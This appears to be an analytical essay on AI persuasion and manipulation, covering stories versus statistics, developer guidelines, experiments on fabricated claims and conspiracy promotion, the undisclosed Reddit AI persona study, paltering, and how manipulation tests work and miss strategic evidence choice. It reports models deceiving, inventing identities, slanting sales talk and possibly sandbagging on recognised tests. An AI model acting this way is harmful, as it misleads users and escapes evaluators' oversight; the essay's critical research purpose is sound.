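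El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider it part of rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work, but manipulation to pick out highly neurotic people and send them messages designed to frighten them. The vulnerability is a reason for the advice in the first case, but only a means of influence in the second. Concealment also matters. If the chatbot tells the man that it chose this story because he mentioned his wife, he can judge whether the comparison is fair, and Susser and colleagues' definition no longer clearly applies.

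Adapting style to the listener should worry us least. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest for risk of harm among the six groups of persuasive mechanisms they examine. In their example, a persuader recommends the train to one traveller because it is fast and to another because it pollutes less. Both travellers get a true reason that matters to them. But personalisation can also make deception and scaremongering work better, so the low risk of personalisation by itself is only mildly reassuring.

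The "same content" condition is also hard to meet. Ecker and colleagues' corrections met it, but the story of the boy on the bicycle and the trial figures don't. If a chatbot tells one mother the story and gives another the figures, only the second can estimate the risk. To vary the style but not the content, the chatbot has to put the figures in both messages.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

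Several of these accounts refer to what a manipulator intends or cares about, and it is unclear whether a language model intends or cares about anything. Noggle illustrates the problem with an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases or votes. The algorithm could easily end up with methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately.

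The reward model that picked replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments had much the same design. Its scores did not depend on whether a reply gave the participant a good reason.

Noggle sets out several possible responses. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does, so algorithms don't manipulate. Many people will dislike both. We could say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense than people do. We could apply Klenk's test to the system and ask whether any concern for reasons affects how it operates. Or we could hold designers responsible for not taking enough care to keep manipulative methods out. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* describes a similar risk that people who use generative AI without meaning harm may manipulate others without realizing it.

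The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns what the output is likely to do and how. Under this definition, a model that tells frightening and unrepresentative stories because people on the internet do, or because training rewarded it for them, produces manipulative output even if it never predicts anything about the listener. The argument against strategic choice misses this case. Strategic choice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. To protect listeners, we should also worry about styles that models copy from people or that training reinforces.

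### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats non-manipulation as part of honesty. Under these guidelines, Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also counts selective framing as deception when it is meant to create a false impression, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

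These rules combine several philosophical accounts. "Accurate and relevant" is close to Noggle's norms for beliefs and emotions, while the ban on exploiting weaknesses and the disclosure test resemble Susser and colleagues' account. A true and typical patient story easily satisfies the rules. The holiday story for the widower fails because his grief has no bearing on whether he needs a holiday from this company, and a chatbot could hardly explain to him why it had picked that moment.

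OpenAI focuses more on whose goals the model is serving. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* says that the assistant must not pursue goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough, rather than say that the user should definitely upgrade. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions.

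Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* says the February 2025 version forbids the model from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Of OpenAI's rules, this one bears most directly on evidence. Someone who asks about climate policy, for example, should hear both the economic and the environmental arguments. Telling a story about a rare case without saying that it is rare would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Telling a story instead of giving equally favourable figures might be fine, since both represent the same side.

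OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update on August 18, 2026, with changes on relationships with teenagers, false premises in users' questions and being clear about a model's limits, along with a few small edits. None of the named changes concerns persuasion.

Businesses that build on these models often want to persuade people. OpenAI lets them adjust a model's style and give it a specialised role, but doesn't let them make it pretend to be neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda. One example in the *Model Spec* is a shop's AI assistant whose operator tells it to steer conversations towards the shop's own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant in the approved reply says no and offers to describe similar products from the shop. Customers expect this from a shop. By the same reasoning, a vaccination clinic could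 probably instruct its chatbot to use patients' stories, as long as parents know they are talking to the clinic and the stories don't mislead them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits itself to a stricter standard in ChatGPT, promising not to use its own system messages to compromise the model's objectivity.

Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts to the person it is talking to, so writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't break them. Whether Claude should draft a campaign's tailored messages therefore depends on the harm those messages might do. OpenAI's rules allow its models to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. If a campaign asked for a story for anxious voters and statistics for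 confident ones, writing them would come close to breaking this rule, even if both messages were true.

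## False figures, invented stories and selective truths

Statistics and stories mislead in different ways, and rules against misleading people are hard to apply without knowing how each does it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication (producing false content) from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through their framing or emphasis. A false vaccine statistic and an invented patient are both fabrications, but the mother could look up the statistic.

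### False figures

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments mostly gave accurate information, but they were less accurate when the prompt told them to argue with facts. A language model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to argue with facts and 78 percent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding shares were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment and 72 and 82 percent in another.

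The information prompt also produced more claims, so the number of false ones rose faster than these percentages suggest. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, the information prompt would give a person nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of two, and about 15 accurate ones instead of eight. Either increase could explain why the prompt persuaded people.

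Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product and did not add to persuasion. After they adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

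Inaccuracy could be a by-product of making more claims. For example, a model that makes four claims about a sugar tax can use the four with the best support. If it has to make 25, it will probably include some with little support, and it has more chances to get a date or a percentage wrong.

However, the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40. Participants in the two groups therefore read nearly the same mix of true and false claims, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a model could persuade by lying skilfully.

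A smaller experiment, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), also tested invented statistics by telling GPT-4o-mini that it could make up realistic figures and sources if no real ones existed. The model moved people toward its position in 43.5 percent of debates, compared with 42.7 percent without that instruction. A version that also tailored its figures to the listener reached 51 percent. But the experiment had only 33 participants, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points. In one debate, a helper model supplied a survey figure from a "Digital Safety Institute", but the reply the participant saw attributed it only to "a study", which a reader could hardly check.

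Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Open-source models were 2.2 points less accurate when a reward model picked their replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well make fewer errors.

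If falsehoods are only a by-product, a persuader with a good case could avoid them and be almost as persuasive, but someone arguing for a false conclusion may need them more.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

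The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the AI's supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory. The prompts allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the third row.

| Model | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims in promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
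| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o raised belief about as well as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. (Costello and colleagues call this result exploratory because they did not register that experiment separately in advance.)

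The instruction worked in two ways. In 15 percent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the average across all conversations was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by nearly 8 points in the others. By this arithmetic, about half of the instruction's effect came from the model failing to argue its side and half from its arguments being weaker.

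Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4 percent of cases, argued against it in 62.5 percent and refused in 15.6 percent. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince, and only 3.6 percent of its claims were false. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but the Claude, Gemini and Grok models usually promoted them when instructed to.

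The models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most, though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of the other two. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

Participants did not seem to notice that the promoters' evidence was worse. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more new information. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. But that correction came immediately, from an AI that had the whole transcript, and people outside an experiment seldom get such a correction.

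### Stories from a life the AI has not lived

A chatbot can quote a true statistic as honestly as a doctor can, but it can't honestly tell a story about its own life. If it writes that its daughter was back on her bicycle the day after her vaccination, the story is either invented or taken from someone else. It could instead retell a real parent's story and say whose it is, or invent an example and say that it's invented.

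A story of harm may be less effective when an AI system honestly says it happened to someone else. In Kubin and colleagues' research, people respected an opponent who had personally suffered harm more than one who had only read about a victim, so an AI system could gain respect by pretending to be the victim.

An invented story also gives the listener no evidence, because a model can make up a healthy vaccinated child however dangerous the vaccine is, just as a doctor can find one by searching thousands of patients. If the mother doesn't know the child is invented, she may count the story as one more real case.

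Accuracy scores mostly fail to detect invented people in stories. The 81 percent accuracy figure from the 2025 political experiments covers only checkable claims, so it is little help in estimating how many of the people in the models' stories were real.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts with invented lives to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts did not disclose that an AI wrote their comments. According to the moderators' public post, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

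People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17 percent of the AI's generic comments earned one, compared with 3 percent of human comments. The rate was 18 percent when the AI also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. It was 9 percent for a model trained to imitate successful comments. No user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

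The experiment can't show that the invented lives contributed to this success. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment, but they didn't randomize whether a comment used a false identity. Each AI comment was also selected from 16 drafts, whereas the human success rate came from ordinary comments on the forum. The analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded those that had since been deleted.

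The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. They filed an ethics complaint, objecting that nobody had consented and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission again. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared, so they evidently did not consider a false identity harmful in itself.

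The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but it considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university now said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

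Companies could also benefit from inventing satisfied customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined AI shopping assistants instructed to promote sponsored books. The assistants embellished their descriptions of sponsored books 43 percentage points more often than those of other books, and used social proof (appeals to what other people choose or like) 33 points more often. Fabrication was only 3 points more common. Social proof covers much more than testimonials, so it is unclear how often the assistants invented a satisfied reader.

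### How true evidence misleads

A persuader can avoid every falsehood in these examples and still leave the mother badly misinformed. Suppose a study of several million children, far larger than the doctor's trial, finds the following (all the numbers are invented):

| | Per 100,000 unvaccinated children | Per 100,000 vaccinated children |
|---|---|---|
| Heart inflammation | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital stay because of the disease | 200 | 20 |

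An opponent of the vaccine tells the mother about a six-year-old girl who developed heart inflammation four days after her injection. He adds that the vaccine triples a child's risk of this illness. Both statements are true. But the vaccine adds only 2 cases per 100,000 children, so if the mother thinks it causes the illness in 1 child in 100, she is overestimating the danger by a factor of 500.

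"Triples" is a relative risk, which is the ratio of two risks and not the size of either. It would be just as true if the risk rose from 10 to 30 in 100. To interpret it, the mother needs the base rate, or how often unvaccinated children get the illness (here, 1 in 100,000).

The story leaves out the same information. Among a million vaccinated children, about 30 would develop heart inflammation, enough for a chatbot to tell a different true story every day for a month. About 10 of them would have fallen ill without the vaccine, so the vaccine may not have caused the girl's illness. The opponent also says nothing about the disease, though vaccinating 100,000 children prevents 180 hospital stays and causes 2 cases of heart inflammation.

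Supporters of the vaccine can mislead her just as easily. They could truthfully say that 99.997 percent of vaccinated children don't get heart inflammation, which sounds as if the vaccine carries no risk of it, although the figure for unvaccinated children is 99.999 percent. The doctor's trial could also give her false confidence. At 3 cases per 100,000, a group of 20,000 vaccinated children would have 0.6 cases on average, so the trial would probably have seen none. Finding equal numbers of seriously ill children in both groups therefore can't rule out a side effect this rare.

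### Why fact-checking misses it

Fact-checkers usually compare claims with the evidence one at a time. Hospital records would confirm the girl's illness, and the large study would confirm that the risk triples. The false belief is the mother's own conclusion that the vaccine is dangerous, which the opponent never had to state.

Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. Costello and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o paltered when told to be accurate, since it still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Those conversations may still have contained some false claims, but they show that a conversation can mislead people even when its average accuracy is high.

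A stricter checker could also verify that the message includes all the important facts. That would catch the missing base rate, but *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) found that models can slant a message without dropping facts. The study gave 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting people to enrol or invest.

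When given a goal, the models still included 98.5 percent of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6 percent in the neutral summaries. But they put favourable facts earlier. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first in about 11 more of every 100. All 12 models also used wording that suited the goal better, such as calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". The slant was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

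Some of this is ordinary advocacy, and a reader who gets all six facts can still weigh them. The test also gave models little reason to omit anything, since six short facts fit easily into a summary. A chatbot that chooses among thousands of facts about a vaccine can be much more selective.

A model can learn to palter, or mislead with true statements, without being told to. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says a fund has "demonstrated strong returns" but omits its high risks. The researchers studied Llama models trained to give replies that people rate highly. In a simulated shop, paltering became more common after this training. Its estimated harm to the customer, measured by how well the purchase turned out, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, more than the harm from unsupported claims. The models are old and small,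 and human raters often disagreed about which replies were misleading. But the result shows how training could reinforce selective truths simply because customers like hearing them.

Listeners can't be relied on to notice the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability and other subjects, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust, following a reliable AI 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent. The mother would rarely get such feedback. If she refuses the vaccine and her daughter stays healthy, as most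 unvaccinated children would, she will have no sign that she misjudged the risk.

A button for checking the chatbot's claims might help with plain falsehoods. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Verification reduced trust only among people who clicked to check, which nearly half of those with the option did. But if the mother clicked, the tool would confirm that the girl fell ill and that the vaccine triples the risk, and she might become more certain of the wrong conclusion.

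## What tests for AI manipulation measure and miss

The story of the girl with heart inflammation is true, so a fact-check wouldn't flag it. Catching it requires testing how a message affects people. Researchers and AI companies have built several tests for manipulation in recent years. Most count manipulative behaviour in a model's messages, and a few also measure whether the messages affect people. A model could choose strategically between stories and statistics and still pass most of these tests.

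### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured both the manipulative behaviour of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its effects on people. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). Each participant made a choice about public policy, finance or health. The policy choices concerned national issues, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

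People first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one option, and the rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money in the risky fund. In half of these conversations, the prompt also required particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, it mentioned no tactics and prohibited deceiving the person or inventing information.

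Afterwards, people gave their position again and had chances to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or try the supplement. (The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, as the researchers explained at the end.)

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale they already leaned towards. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the AI or the cards favoured. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the percentage of people who made each change, out of those whose first rating made it possible, and the percentage who gave up money.

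| Domain | Outcome | Cards | AI not told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Gave up money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| | Belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Gave up money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| | Belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
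| | Gave up money | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The study reports these results as odds ratios, where 1 means that the AI did as well as the cards. For strengthened beliefs, the AI told to manipulate had an odds ratio of 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In health, the AI not told to manipulate strengthened beliefs significantly less often than the cards did.

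Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers pooled the AI and card groups for these comparisons, so the differences don't establish that AI manipulation works better or worse in India. People there may just donate more readily or use rating scales differently. The policy issues also varied by country.

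### How often the model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how much its messages change what people believe or do). To measure propensity, they had a language model look for eight cues in Gemini's responses. Four put pressure on the listener: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, social pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The other four were making false promises, blaming or belittling an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, and making them doubt their own perception.

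At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when the prompt called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when it did not. So Gemini sometimes used these tactics merely because it had a goal. But in public policy, the only domain where the researchers counted cues, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. For example, 40 percent of people signed the petition after talking to the AI with instructions to manipulate, and 39 percent after talking to the other one. With about 1,200 people in each group, the margin of error for that gap is roughly 4 points, so the instructions may have helped slightly.

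In conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or do what it urged. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. (These are the corrected results, published after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.) Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone kept disagreeing, in which case the disagreement would explain both the appeal and its failure, so these results don't show that fear backfires. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning which tactics Gemini uses.

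The cue counts are rough. The judging model was right about 95 percent of clear examples but only 57 percent of difficult ones. The difficult examples were all responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so many were borderline and none were obvious negatives. On a small sample of these, experts agreed only weakly with the judge and even less with ordinary people. The judge's errors probably don't explain the whole gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent, but either figure could be far from the true rate.

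### Why the AI did worst in health

The cards explain much of the AI's poor result in health. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of more people in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent). Its odds ratio against the cards was much higher in finance because the cards there strengthened the beliefs of only 17 percent of people, compared with 58 percent in health. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the same AI result in finance would have given an odds ratio of about 0.71 instead of 4.76. The results for flipped beliefs fit the researchers' conclusion better, since the AI flipped 65 percent in finance and 55 percent in health.

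The cards' content and effects both differed by topic. The health cards were short first-person reviews, supposedly from a focus group. In one, a user of the faster sleeping tablet reported being "out cold in 15 minutes". The finance cards gave analysts' views, such as that a fund with 500 companies can survive the failure of one. The policy cards listed arguments supposedly from web searches. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the other cards.

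These reviews are personal testimonials, which many researchers count as narrative evidence. Their success could reflect the finding by Freling and colleagues that stories persuade better than statistics on health topics, but this is only a conjecture. Xu found no such advantage for health topics overall, and the finance cards contained few statistics to compare the reviews with. People may also form strong opinions more easily about a sleeping tablet than about an index fund. To test the idea, researchers could write investors' testimonials for the funds and analysts' views for the supplements, then randomly assign both kinds of card within each domain.

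The AI also seems to have been worse at conversing about health. When it wasn't told to manipulate, people rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, a chatbot without that training could be more persuasive about health than Gemini was in this study.

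### What the eight cues leave out

None of the eight cues covers the choice between stories and statistics. If a chatbot told the mother about the boy on the bicycle because it predicted that figures would bore her, the judge would find no fear, guilt or false promise in the message. The judge's verdict would be the same if the chatbot had picked the story at random or told it to everyone.

The cue for fear might catch some misleading evidence, because its definition includes exaggerating real dangers. A judge could flag the claim that the vaccine triples the risk of heart inflammation, but it would need the baseline risk, which is 1 in 100,000. The true story of the sick girl is even harder to flag, because nothing in it is exaggerated.

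A model could look less manipulative as it became better at choosing evidence. Suppose its developers reward it for changing people's minds, and it learns that crude appeals to fear put people off while a well-chosen true story does not. Its propensity score would fall while its efficacy rose. The efficacy measure would capture the extra persuasion but couldn't identify its cause, because a conversation with Gemini differs from a set of cards in length, content and the chance to ask questions.

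King (2026) announced the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and contrasted an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. This contrast leaves out an AI that misleads people with facts, and one that tells a frightening story because the danger is real and the listener has underestimated it.

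The existing conversations could provide some evidence about strategic choice. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data. Anyone with the transcripts could label each response as a story, a statistic or a mixture, then check whether the labels varied with what the participant had just written. This would require no new participants, but the evidence would be weak, because people who mention their families may get stories in reply for reasons other than strategy.

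### Tests that count attempts and tactics

Many tests use a simulated listener, which makes them cheap to run on thousands of topics, but they don't measure whether the persuasion works. APE, the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval from the research group FAR.AI, counts how often a model tries to persuade when prompted to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes the test, which has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions to inciting serious crimes. One model plays the persuader, another plays the listener, and a third judges whether the persuader tried to persuade.

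Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10 percent of cases on clearly harmful topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried. Gemini's rate was about 90 percent when the researchers had it reason briefly, but about 25 percent when they let it reason at length.

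APE is useful for testing whether a model will argue for terrorism at all. It is less useful for studying persuasion about the vaccine, because models rarely refuse to argue about ordinary topics, and APE counts an attempt the same way whether it consists of a story or a table of figures.

Other tests measure tactics. PersuSafety, described in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), records whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task. If the model complies, a judging model scores each unethical strategy from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts designed to elicit one of six "dark patterns", such as flattering the user or trying to keep them in the conversation.

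*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, combines 809 measures of good and bad behaviour from 26 benchmarks. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 53.1 percent of evaluations. The platform is broad enough that it could include a measure of how models use evidence, such as whether a model that tells a story about an outcome also says how common that outcome is.

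However, simulated listeners can distort even a simple count of manipulative cues. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's responses containing such cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it did not. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation. A model that adapts its evidence to the listener might be especially hard to study this way, since a simulated listener may react to stories quite differently from a person.

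AI companies also set thresholds for how dangerous a model may become before they add protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes one for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A threshold like Google DeepMind's applies whether a model uses threats or well-matched stories, provided the effect is large enough. The gains from choosing between stories and statistics are probably far too small to reach it on their own.

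Thresholds based on effects also require precise measurement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports no evidence that the model's greater propensity to manipulate made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimated odds of flipping someone's belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the experiment had too few participants to confirm a difference. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive. The data lean that way, but the estimate is so imprecise that much of the apparent increase could be due to chance.

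### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues emphasise that both bans apply only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

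A true story could fall under the first ban, because a technique can be manipulative without being deceptive. Suppose a chatbot tells the story of the girl with heart inflammation to frighten parents out of vaccinating, and leaves out how rare the illness is. A court could reasonably find that this impairs the parents' ability to make an informed decision. It would be very hard to apply Article 5 to the story of the boy on the bicycle if the chatbot told it with the trial figures. It would also be very hard to apply it to a misleading story that gets a child vaccinated, since the child is better off, even though many philosophers would call that manipulation.

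The requirement of significant harm is harder to apply to a single conversation. In the invented figures for the large vaccine study, vaccination cut hospital stays from 200 to 20 per 100,000 children. If one mother refuses, her daughter's risk of a hospital stay rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is too little to make harm "likely". But if a chatbot tells a million mothers the girl's story and persuades 1 in 50 not to vaccinate, 20,000 more children go unvaccinated and about 36 more end up in hospital. The Act refers to groups as well as individuals, so the number of people a system reaches could matter a great deal.

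The second ban may not cover the chatbot that sells a holiday to the widower, because grief is not on its list of vulnerabilities. A chatbot that tells someone deep in debt a carefully chosen story about a lucky investor would fit better. It's also unclear when a style that a model picked up in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative, although the Act covers techniques that have a distorting effect as well as those intended to have one.

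The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should assess and reduce. Such manipulation strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also includes harmful manipulation among its main risks.

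A true message can still fall under the Code, which mentions persuasion and targeting separately from deception. A model that gave each of millions of voters whichever true story or statistic would move them most could be the kind of risk the Code covers, if the result distorted their beliefs, but one doctor's chatbot talking to one mother would not be. Developers are expected to manage this risk under the Code, which doesn't ban particular messages. To manage the risk from a model's choice between stories and statistics, they would need a test that detects that choice.

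### A test for strategic choice

A test for this kind of manipulation has to establish whether stories or statistics persuade different groups of people better, and then whether the model chooses between them accordingly. Researchers could begin by recruiting some parents who doubt that a vaccine is safe and others who accept that it is but keep putting off the appointment. They could randomly assign half of each group to read a story and half to read statistics. To keep the content the same, the story could follow a mother whose doctor takes her through the trial figures. The researchers should use the results from some of the parents to work out which style suits which group, and the results from the rest to measure how much more persuasive it is to match the style to the group.

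In the next part, the model chooses the style. The researchers ask it to persuade a parent and vary only whether the parent doubts the vaccine or keeps postponing it. They don't mention evidence styles or the results of their experiment. They then count how often the model tells a story to each kind of parent. This part needs no human participants. To detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the use of stories, they would need about 400 messages for each description, ideally on many topics, because a model's answers to one prompt tend to be similar.

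A difference would show that the model adapts to the listener, but it takes more checks to tell whether the choice is strategic. The researchers can see whether the difference disappears when they ask the model only to inform the parent. They can also ask the model, in separate conversations, to forecast how far each message would move each parent. A model that chooses strategically should tend to pick the message it forecasts will work better, even when the forecast is wrong.

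The human results can't show on their own whether a choice was strategic. A model may tell doubters stories because it wrongly believes they love stories. That choice would be strategic, but it wouldn't make the model more persuasive. The human results are needed to find out whether the model's choices do make it more persuasive.

The model might also behave differently if it recognises the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chemical and biological weapons assessment. The same concern applies here, because a list of parents who differ in one detail looks artificial. Researchers could hide the detail in a longer, natural conversation, but they would have less control over everything else in it.

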